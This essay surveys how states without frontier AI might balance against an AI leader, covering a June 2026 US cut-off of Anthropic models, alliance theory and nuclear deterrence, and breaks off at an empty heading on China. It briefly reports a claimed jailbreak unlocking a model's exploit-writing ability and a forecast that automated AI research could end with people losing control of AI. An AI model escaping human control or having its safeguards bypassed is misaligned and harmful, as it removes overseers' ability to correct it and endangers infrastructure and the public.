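# How states without advanced AI may respond to a shift in international power

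## Who is disadvantaged, and what balancing means

Advanced AI could shift power between states. The companies that build the most capable systems of the day (frontier AI) are mainly in the United States and China, and those systems may bring military and economic gains that other countries cannot match. A disadvantaged state has neither its own frontier AI nor assured access to another state's, and expects to lose relative power as a result. It might enlarge its arsenal, seek new kinds of weapons, race to catch up, try to stop the leader, or bargain for protection and access. International relations scholars have studied all of these responses in earlier power shifts, and call the ones that resist the stronger side "balancing".

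### The cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026 many governments learned how easily they could lose access to American AI. On 2 June the American company Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use a model called Mythos Preview to search their own software for security flaws. The expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Ten days later the US government ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two newer models, Mythos 5 and its more limited public version, Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way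 to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to do so, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Accounts of the episode tend to conflate the models. The Glasswing announcement concerned Mythos Preview, which the order did not name, and Anthropic said its other models would stay available. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* nevertheless says the 150 organisations lost Mythos 5, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities. It is therefore unclear how much allied institutions lost.

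The government seems to have been worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. An American company had warned officials that researchers had found one that unlocked the model's ability to discover unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic disagreed. The demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already public, and it said other available models could find them without a jailbreak.

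The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American controls on dual-use exports, uses such letters to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for this letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation against diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the licence requirement applied to foreign persons everywhere, whatever their country or purpose, so on paper a Canadian water utility needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence service. The firm calls this breadth unprecedented.

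It is doubtful that the department had this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that someone who sends a prompt to Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has released the technology to that person. BIS itself had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. The department would most likely reply that a foreign laboratory can copy part of a model's ability by asking it enough questions and training a new model on the answers, which is called distillation. But the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled software, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee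 that the order had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). That testimony probably matters more to a foreign government than the lawsuit, because although a court might one day narrow the power, one department had used it in an afternoon, on evidence it had shared with Anthropic only orally.

Allied leaders reacted within days. On 14 June, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said it would be a mistake to accept the situation and not "build out and diversify" (Fortune, 2026). The European Commission warned the same day that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. A day later, its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and concluded that it needed technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU official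 says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, then met at Evian in France. On the first evening, several delegations discussed a plan with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to let "trusted partners" keep access to cutting-edge US AI models. Diplomats quoted in The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* said that these partners could be countries or companies. French President Macron warned that American AI firms would suffer too if Washington could cut off access overnight, and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted unrestricted access for democracies that have critical infrastructure to protect. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*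 (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the proposal, but nothing binding came of it.

The US government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence for Mythos 5, and Anthropic announced that some American operators of critical infrastructure could use the model again. He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access returned on 1 July. The return came with conditions. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and Lutnick wrote that officials had used the interval to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the first release of its own new model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

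The order showed that allies' access depended on a decision in Washington in which they had no part. But none of this shows that the United States set out to coerce its friends, since the order affected American customers as much as European ones and lasted less than three weeks. The reactions are also evidence, though modest. Allied governments asked for their access to be restored and talked of building their own systems, and none of those whose responses the press reported threatened retaliation.

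### How large the gap is

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes in broad terms how AI capabilities and resources were distributed in October 2026. American companies make the most powerful models, and the United States and China together hold a large share of the world's computing power, investment and leading researchers. Most firm numbers are older.

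Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the large AI computing clusters in their dataset and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's total and omitted clusters that owners keep secret, so the Chinese share is especially uncertain. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. These figures leave out much of what the Chinese state spends. The same report counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones.

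In June 2026, Mistral, the leading French AI company, was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly one-fortieth of Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. Valuations reflect investors' hopes and are a poor guide to what a model can do, but Mistral also appears to trail technically. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said after the cut-off that the company had "fallen far behind" over two years, and that Europe lacked large data centres and the power generation to run them (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*).

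How long a lead lasts matters as much as its size. In early June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. If that is right, a state that cannot build such a model may still be able to buy or download one a year later. Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the gap between the best systems and the cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". When the premium is small, a country without a frontier developer is at little disadvantage. When it is large and progress is fast, they expect the United States to ration its best systems severely.

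### Three kinds of disadvantaged state

China is the main example of a trailing great power. Its companies build advanced models, which most disadvantaged states cannot do, but the best American systems are ahead of them and Washington restricts the chips China can buy. China also has nuclear weapons and a large industrial base. Russia has a bigger nuclear arsenal but is much further behind in AI. Both have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. As long as they trust that capability, an American lead in AI reduces their influence and might make them lose the next conventional war, but it does not threaten their survival. They have most reason to fear an AI system that finds their submarines and mobile missiles or disables their command networks. It is disputed whether a lead could go that far and amount to a decisive strategic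 advantage that would let one state impose its will on all the others permanently.

Middle powers such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan, India and South Korea have real economic or military weight but cannot match the United States or China in AI. For most of them, the country that might cut off their access to advanced AI is also the one that protects them. Germany and Japan rely on American nuclear forces, so a German or Japanese government that armed itself against an American lead would endanger the alliance that keeps it safe. France, Britain and India have their own nuclear weapons, which gives them a little more freedom to act. Some middle powers also have something to trade because they control a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. The Dutch firm ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the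 most advanced chips.

Most small and poor states have neither a nuclear deterrent nor control of a chokepoint, and few have the electricity or capital for a large data centre. They will use AI that others build, so their practical concern is who supplies it and on what terms. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them, reduce their dependence on suppliers as long as companies keep publishing them. Poverty does not always prevent a state from building a deterrent. North Korea is among the poorest states in the world, and it built nuclear weapons because its government was willing to fund them at the population's expense.

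The group of disadvantaged countries changes over time. By the definition above, a country with assured access to someone else's frontier AI is not disadvantaged, and on 11 June 2026 many American allies would have said they had such access.

### Balancing, bandwagoning and their limits

Most writers start from Kenneth Waltz's theory. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that states live in anarchy, meaning only that no higher authority can protect them, so each must look to its own survival. In his view, the most powerful state is the most dangerous to the rest, whatever its present intentions, because intentions change. Weaker states therefore tend to line up against the strongest. In 1813, for example, Austria joined Britain, Russia and Prussia against France, although it had been Napoleon's ally the year before.

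Stephen Walt thought this left out too much. During the Cold War, Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States against the Soviet Union, which was weaker but nearer. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he proposed that states balance against threats, and that how threatening a state is depends on its total resources, its proximity, its offensive capability and how aggressive its intentions appear. A lead in AI adds to a state's resources and probably to its offensive capability, but it doesn't change the state's proximity or determine its intentions. Waltz's account implies that America's allies should begin to draw away from it as its lead grows, while Walt's implies that they need not unless American conduct gives them reason to fear it. An order that treats Canadians the same as Russians is a small example of such conduct.

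A state can balance internally, by building up its own strength, or externally, by allying with others. The Soviet Union balanced internally when it rushed to build an atomic bomb, which it tested in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. France and Russia, a republic and an autocracy with little in common, balanced externally when they completed an alliance in 1894 because both feared Germany. Internal balancing is slower but does not depend on other states' promises. External balancing has a particular weakness in AI, because ten countries without a frontier developer cannot match a country that has one unless they also pool money, chips and staff.

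In separate 2005 articles, Robert Pape and T. V. Paul used the term "soft balancing" for resistance that stops short of arms and alliances. Their main example was the run-up to the Iraq war, when France, Germany and Russia withheld UN Security Council approval and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish soil. Sceptics such as Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied that this was ordinary diplomatic disagreement under a new label, and the invasion did go ahead. The same doubt applies to European calls for technological sovereignty, which could be the beginning of soft balancing against the United States or just industrial policy with a good justification.

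Bandwagoning, the opposite of balancing, means siding with the stronger state. Hungary and Romania joined the Axis in November 1940, when Germany had beaten France and looked unstoppable. Fear explains part of this, but Hungary had also just received territory through German arbitration, and Randall Schweller has argued that states bandwagon for profit at least as often as out of fear. Cheap access to the best AI would be a considerable profit for a state that sided with the leading AI power.

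The prediction that states will balance against a dominant power is less dependable than the theory's fame suggests. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) looked at eight international systems across more than two thousand years and found no general tendency towards balance; often one state came to dominate. No coalition formed against the United States after 1991 either, and Wohlforth had explained this by the size of its lead, which made balancing look hopeless. If he was right, a moderate AI lead that rivals think they can still close may provoke more balancing than an enormous one.

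### The security dilemma

Two states can arm against each other even though neither wants a fight. John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. The steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, they respond, and the first state finds its fears confirmed. The standard example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. Britain depended on imported food and saw any large German fleet as a mortal danger, while German leaders said they needed one to protect their trade. The example is contested because many historians think Germany meant to challenge Britain and that British fears were correct. This ambiguity is part of the problem, since a government in such a race has to act before it can be sure what its rival intends.

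Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence and when others cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition applies to AI for cyber operations. Glasswing's partners use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own code, but an attacker would want the same list of flaws. When the United States gives such a model to its own power companies, a foreign military cannot check that the United States isn't also using it to prepare attacks. The first condition is harder to judge. Anthropic hopes that defenders will eventually have a permanent advantage, but by its own account, machines now find flaws faster than people can verify and patch them.

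### Five possible responses

The responses open to a disadvantaged state depend on what it already has, and few states could attempt more than two or three of the five below. Some responses also work against each other. For example, a country that starts a weapons programme will find it harder to bargain for access.

| Response | What it needs | Which states could attempt it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger arsenals | An existing nuclear force, fissile material, missile production and money | China and Russia on a large scale; France, Britain, India, Pakistan and North Korea on a smaller one |
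| New weapons of mass destruction | Enrichment or reprocessing plants for a nuclear weapon, or laboratories for a chemical or biological one; secrecy, or a readiness to bear sanctions | Middle powers with an advanced nuclear industry, such as Japan and South Korea; Iran; for chemical and biological weapons, some poorer states too |
| Catching up in AI | Advanced chips, electricity, researchers and capital, or a frontier small enough to follow with open-weight models | China alone; middle powers only if they pool their resources; small states only as users of other countries' models |
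| Stopping the leader | Good intelligence on the leader's programme, the means to damage it, and a way to survive retaliation | China and Russia; a few others by covert or cyber means |
| Bargaining | Something the leader wants, such as a chokepoint, a market, energy, territory for bases or diplomatic support | Most middle powers; small states chiefly in groups; China and Russia over mutual limits |

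## How an AI lead becomes a threat to other states

A better AI model gives one government power over another only if people can turn it into weapons, intrusions into foreign networks or economic output, and each of these takes time and can fail. An AI lead could threaten another state in four ways: stronger conventional forces, cyber attacks, faster economic growth, and the ability to find that state's nuclear weapons or shoot them down. Countries without nuclear weapons have most to fear from the first three, while the last matters most to Russia and China.

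### Better conventional forces

The political scientist Michael Horowitz compared AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He saw it as an enabling technology that armed forces could use to steer drones, sort intelligence or coordinate a battle. For example, the American military started Project Maven to automate the analysis of drone video. Horowitz also thought that large numbers of cheap, networked drones could make expensive aircraft and ships vulnerable. That would reverse the preference for quality over quantity that modern armed forces have had since the Second World War.

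Horowitz argues that whether a country gets these benefits depends on what the technology costs and how much its armed forces must reorganise to use it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals were devoted to battleships and saw carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could strike on its own. Every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to project power quickly. Horowitz saw resistance like that of the British admirals in the American failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers autonomously. Project Maven was easier to introduce because it did not threaten the fighter pilots and other elites who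 dominate the services.

If he is right, the country with the best models may gain less military power from them than a rival that reorganises faster. His evidence is limited, though, because he was writing about narrow systems built for single tasks, and in 2018 he knew of no use of AI that had changed how armies fight. His historical cases also concern machines that people had to learn to use. A system that could plan logistics or write its own control software might shorten that learning, but admirals would still have to agree to give up existing ships.

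Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. James Fearon, another political scientist, argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even if an AGI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would have to build the factories, train the units and make thousands of small decisions on which their interests conflict. Early users of a new technology can still win territory before others adapt. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that the technology will favour the defender once both sides have it, because an attacker has to cross open ground under much better surveillance.

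### Cyber attack

Cyberattacks need no factories, so they are probably the most direct way to turn an AI model into usable power. An attacker has to find a flaw in the target's software, write code that exploits it, enter the network, stay there unnoticed and cause serious damage at the right moment. Models like Mythos can help with the first two steps.

Power grids and waterworks are especially vulnerable to cyberattack, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives. Operators often cannot shut these systems down to install a fix, and some of the software comes from companies that have gone out of business, so flaws can remain for years or even decades. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. They say such a weapon could give a state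 "subnuclear dominance", the ability to subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence.

The later steps are harder because an intruder who stays in a network for months risks discovery, and defenders can use AI to search for intruders. Fearon adds that if both sides suspect hidden intrusions, neither can be confident that a complex military operation will work, which might make both more cautious. A one-sided lead is more dangerous because a state that could clear its own networks of intruders while depriving an opponent's commanders of information would have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a short time. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic, or whether the opponent would notice in time.

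### Faster economic growth

An AI lead can also become a threat more slowly, through economic growth. The American think tank CNAS (2018) points out that past industrial revolutions significantly changed the balance of power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a similar change from AI because it turns capital into labour. A country with enough advanced chips could run large numbers of AI workers, so its output would depend less on the size of its population.

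Before that output can threaten other states, companies must reorganise their work around AI, the gains must exceed the cost of chips and electricity, and the government must collect part of the gains and spend it on arms or on influence abroad. This can take a long time. According to the scholar Jeffrey Ding, cited in an essay for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread, and a country's ability to absorb them often mattered more than its ability to invent them.

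A rival's economic growth threatens a state without nuclear weapons in the traditional way, because a richer neighbour can afford a larger army. Fearon doubts that such growth changes much for a nuclear-armed state. Even a country as poor as North Korea is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. That security matters less to a government that mainly fears becoming poor or dependent.

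### Why a lead might grow

An AI lead would matter less if rivals soon caught up, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they might not, because AI could take over AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

Suppose one country reaches this point six months before its rival. At the old speed, it would be six months of progress ahead. At ten times that speed, it makes five years of progress before the rival's acceleration begins. The rival can still catch up if progress then levels off, but if progress continues, the leader may have time to use its lead to build weapons that the rival cannot counter.

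Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that AI engineers' reliance on coding agents may be an early stage of this process. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But the experts were guessing about something nobody had observed, and critics reply that ideas must still go through procurement and production.

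The argument also assumes that the rival cannot steal the results and that the leader can control what it builds. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves think an all-out attempt to automate AI research would most likely end with people losing control of the AI.

If the leader did keep both its secrets and its control, they believe the outcome could be a "strategic monopoly", which is close to what other writers call a decisive strategic advantage. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), this would be demanding because the leader would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to a level it could bear. Against a nuclear-armed state, this means defeating that state's second-strike capability.

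### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, set out three ways a state could protect itself from a rival's nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks through which the rival's leaders would order retaliation. Or it could build defences good enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. AI might help with each, but the technical requirements are very demanding.

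Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on low-frequency sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that detect wakes on the surface. To use this capability in a first strike, the attacker would need sensors across huge areas, including waters its rival contests, and would have to locate every submarine at the same time. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. According to the Modern War Institute essay, AI could also control underwater drones that imitate a real submarine.

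For part of the Cold War, American forces were good at tracking Soviet submarines, because these were noisier than American ones and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy accepts that this could happen again, but notes that it never made possible a splendid first strike, one that would have left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate.

Mobile missile launchers on land are a more promising target, since AI is good at finding patterns in large collections of images. In most unclassified models of such an attack, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the area where a launcher might be. The attacker's warheads are limited, so shrinking the search area helps a great deal. But the defender has some cheap countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster.

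A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch from Russia or China, track perhaps hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. AI could improve the tracking and help tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on decoys, which the other side has a strong incentive to hide or falsify. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy says Washington has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but definitely not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop other means of delivery, such as smuggling bombs into the country.

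Winter-Levy is least sure about command networks. The American network has more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. AI might still find a way in through software, but an attacker could not test its malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to launch a nuclear response if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

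Fearon gives a general argument that deterrence will last. A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it, so he does not see how even an AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success. A leader who ordered one would be risking whole cities on an untested forecast. As long as any serious retaliation remains possible, he says, a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction than a wrestling match. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side with the weaker army may win if it cares more about the outcome.

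By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could make an attack on a rival's nuclear forces feasible. Much of the disagreement is about whether the threatened state would have time to respond. Fearon and Winter-Levy assume that it would notice the danger and adapt, while Lalwani concedes that a sudden leap in AI "could really change the calculus". But the attacker would also need time to build and place sensors and interceptors, however quickly its AI designed them. Software avoids this delay, so a sudden cyber attack on command networks is the most plausible way for a fast leap to beat the defender's countermeasures. Even that might only delay retaliation, and the attacker would still have to find the weapons.

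Nuclear deterrence is more likely to hold for some arsenals than for others. North Korea is Fearon's main example of a poor state that nuclear weapons protect, but its missile force is the one that an expensive American missile defense might stop. North Korea could still retaliate in other ways, including with a conventional missile barrage on Seoul. Russia has much less reason to worry because it has far more weapons and more ways to deliver them. On present evidence, an AI lead seems unlikely to let one state disarm Russia or China, though nobody can rule out methods that have not yet been invented.

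### Why belief may matter more than fact

The leaders of a threatened state will have to decide whether to arm before this debate is settled. They can count another country's planes and missiles, but AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting". Tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often misleading, so two governments can look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. Both might enter a war expecting to win. One might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

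In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test on paper filters, and even then some senior American officials refused to believe the result. According to the Modern War Institute essay, there will probably be no comparable evidence of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. Neither side's intelligence gathering would be good enough to tell when the other had built it.

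Foreign governments may also misjudge who controls the technology. In 2018 Horowitz described DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, as a company that refused to work with military organisations. But after DeepMind's program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the laboratory's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to a 2025 study by Xiao that Patell and Guest cite. That view has since become more reasonable. The US government has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts with a ceiling of $200 million, and in June 2026 it showed that it could make a company withdraw a model within hours.

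Officials have more often described AI as a prize than specified what they fear from a rival's lead. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," Vladimir Putin said in September 2017, adding that nobody should have a monopoly on it. China's national AI strategy of the same year called the technology a "major strategic opportunity" and aimed to build a first-mover advantage. Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These remarks suggest that leaders in all three capitals think the stakes are high, or find it useful to say so, but they don't show that any government expects AI to disarm it.

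Missile defence provides better evidence of the effects of such a fear. After the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, Russia developed new weapons that could get around a missile shield, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead over very long distances. Putin presented these weapons in 2018 as an answer to the American withdrawal, and Fearon agrees that the fear of missile defence seems to have contributed. Russia developed them even though American defences could not have stopped a large Russian strike then and still could not today. Russian planners may have been thinking of future defences, and prestige may have been another motive.

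Uncertainty can restrain states as well as provoke them. A leader who is unsure where an enemy's launchers are has a strong reason not to attack them, and Rendall and colleagues think that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them slower to panic. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, sees the greatest danger in a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, and suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage answers in the same volume that racing already leads companies to cut corners on safety. The risk is probably greatest in a crisis, when even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to launch its own weapons. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered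 its command system.

Fearon's reassuring conclusion that deterrence survives depends on worried states adding decoys, hiding their weapons better or finding new ways to deliver them. He acknowledges a drawback, which is that a worried state is likely to do this whether or not the danger is real, and its rivals will then have to decide what the preparations are for.

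## Larger arsenals and cheaper weapons

A government that fears for its nuclear deterrent has to estimate how many of its weapons would survive an attack. If AI helps a rival find more of its launchers, the government can build more launchers, hide them better, or develop weapons that the rival's defences cannot stop. It can also plan to fire before the attack arrives, or arrange for retaliation even if its leaders are dead. Nuclear-armed states did all of this during the Cold War. States without nuclear weapons have fewer options, and some have turned to cheap drones and cyberattacks.

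### The cost of restoring a deterrent

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a first strike would destroy 80 percent of them, leaving 20. If better sensors and image analysis raised the share destroyed to 95 percent, only five would survive. An increase of less than a fifth in the share destroyed would cut the number of survivors by three quarters. To keep 20 launchers after a strike, the country would then need 400, or 2,000 if the attacker could destroy 99 percent.

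The example assumes that every launcher is equally vulnerable and that no missile defence stops the survivors. Real arsenals are mixed, so a country with submarines at sea could lose every missile silo and still retaliate. If a missile defence stops a share d of the surviving missiles, N(1−k)(1−d) get through. A defence that stopped half of them would raise the requirement from 400 launchers to 800.

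The example also assumes that k stays the same however many launchers the country builds. That is reasonable if the attacker's main difficulty is finding them, because a search method that finds 95 launchers out of 100 might well find 380 out of 400. The assumption fails if the attacker is short of warheads. If it can destroy only 95 targets, 15 extra launchers would be enough to leave 20 survivors out of 115. About 19 decoys would work equally well if the attacker could not recognise them, because it would have to spread its 95 shots over 119 targets and would hit about 80 real launchers on average.

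Hiding launchers may therefore cost less than building more, because a decoy only has to look like a launcher and needs no missile, warhead or trained crew. If decoys, netting and more frequent movement lower k from 0.95 back to 0.80, the country has its 20 survivors without building new missiles. Missiles are slow and expensive to build even for rich countries. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*, a survey for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that America's new Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost.

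Hiding mobile missile launchers has sometimes worked very well. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and a survey commissioned by the US Air Force could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Iran did much worse in June 2025, when Israel said it had knocked out about half of Iran's missile launchers in twelve days. Israel had years of intelligence and almost complete control of the air, which no attacker could count on over Russia or China. Still, the contrast suggests mobile launchers are less safe than they were.

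Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, goes further and argues that AI, combined with phone hacking, drones and sensors in space, can now track mobile missiles and submarines. He compares this with American car insurers, which can tell from a customer's phone whether a parent or a teenager is driving. But those drivers installed the insurer's app in return for a discount, and a missile crew will not cooperate with its trackers in this way.

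Hiding missiles can also be expensive. In 1979 the Carter administration planned to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter. Ronald Reagan abandoned the plan in 1981 after strong local opposition and arguments over its cost.

A country can also do more damage with each missile that survives an attack by putting several warheads on it and aiming them at different targets. This helps to overwhelm missile defences, but it makes other countries' weapons more vulnerable. Kristensen and Korda point out that one such missile could destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. Its owner may want it only for retaliation, but a rival with missiles in silos has a new reason to fire them early in a crisis.

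### What nuclear-armed states are building

The nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda. These totals exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, gives the same estimate for the American stockpile in February.

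| State | Warheads in military stockpile | Changes that bear on surviving an attack or getting past defences |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | New missile submarines; a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo in testing |
| United States | 3,700 | Replacement of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, with long delays |
| China | 620 | New silos, longer-range submarine missiles and early-warning satellites |
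| France | 290 | Two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035; a faster air-launched missile in development |
| Britain | 225 | Four new missile submarines; a ceiling of 260 warheads, up from 225 |
| India | 190 | Occasional submarine patrols, possibly with warheads aboard |
| Pakistan | 170 | Sea-based missiles in testing |
| Israel | 90 | New construction near its Dimona reactor, for an undisclosed purpose |
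| North Korea | 60 | Manoeuvrable missiles designed to evade defences |

Kristensen and Korda list several motives for this work. Old weapons wear out, companies lobby for contracts, and few arms control treaties remain to limit what governments build. They think the most important motive may be that every nuclear-armed state wants to keep a secure second-strike capability as its adversaries' weapons and defences improve. That supports the mechanism in the example, but it is not specific to AI. Russia and China are the best cases for testing how states react when they fear losing their ability to retaliate.

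### Russia after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences, so that each side would remain exposed to the other's retaliation. When the United States withdrew in 2002, it said it needed protection against states such as North Korea and Iran. Russian planners then had to consider that d, in the example, might one day become large.

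Russia responded mostly with new ways to deliver warheads, and its total stockpile is far smaller today than it was in 2002. Besides the Poseidon torpedo, the weapons that Putin presented in 2018 included Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Avangard, a glider that separates from its rocket at the edge of space and manoeuvres towards its target. The heavy Sarmat missile, also presented that year, could approach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding the radars that face north. All of these weapons make more sense as ways to evade missile defences than as ways to protect launchers on the ground.

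Russia's new strategic weapons have arrived slowly. Russia says it had equipped two missile regiments with Avangard by 2023. Sarmat is more than eight years behind schedule. Most of its flight tests have failed, and one failure badly damaged its launch site in 2025. In October 2025 Russia claimed that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, but Kristensen and Korda expect it to take several more years to enter service. Russia also said it had tested Poseidon that month, and the submarine that will carry it may enter service in late 2026. A cruise missile that takes 15 hours to arrive would be useless for a surprise attack on missile silos, so Burevestnik fits Russia's stated aim of being able to retaliate.

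The end of the treaty only partly explains Avangard. Soviet engineers began working on a similar weapon in the 1980s, when Reagan wanted to build a missile shield, and the American withdrawal revived the idea. AI played no visible part in any of this.

Russia's delays still matter for a state that fears AI, because a new delivery system would probably come far too late if an AI advance suddenly exposed the state's launchers. The government would have to rely on quicker measures, such as dispersing its forces, putting them on alert or changing who can order a launch, which are also the measures most likely to frighten its rival.

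### China's build-up

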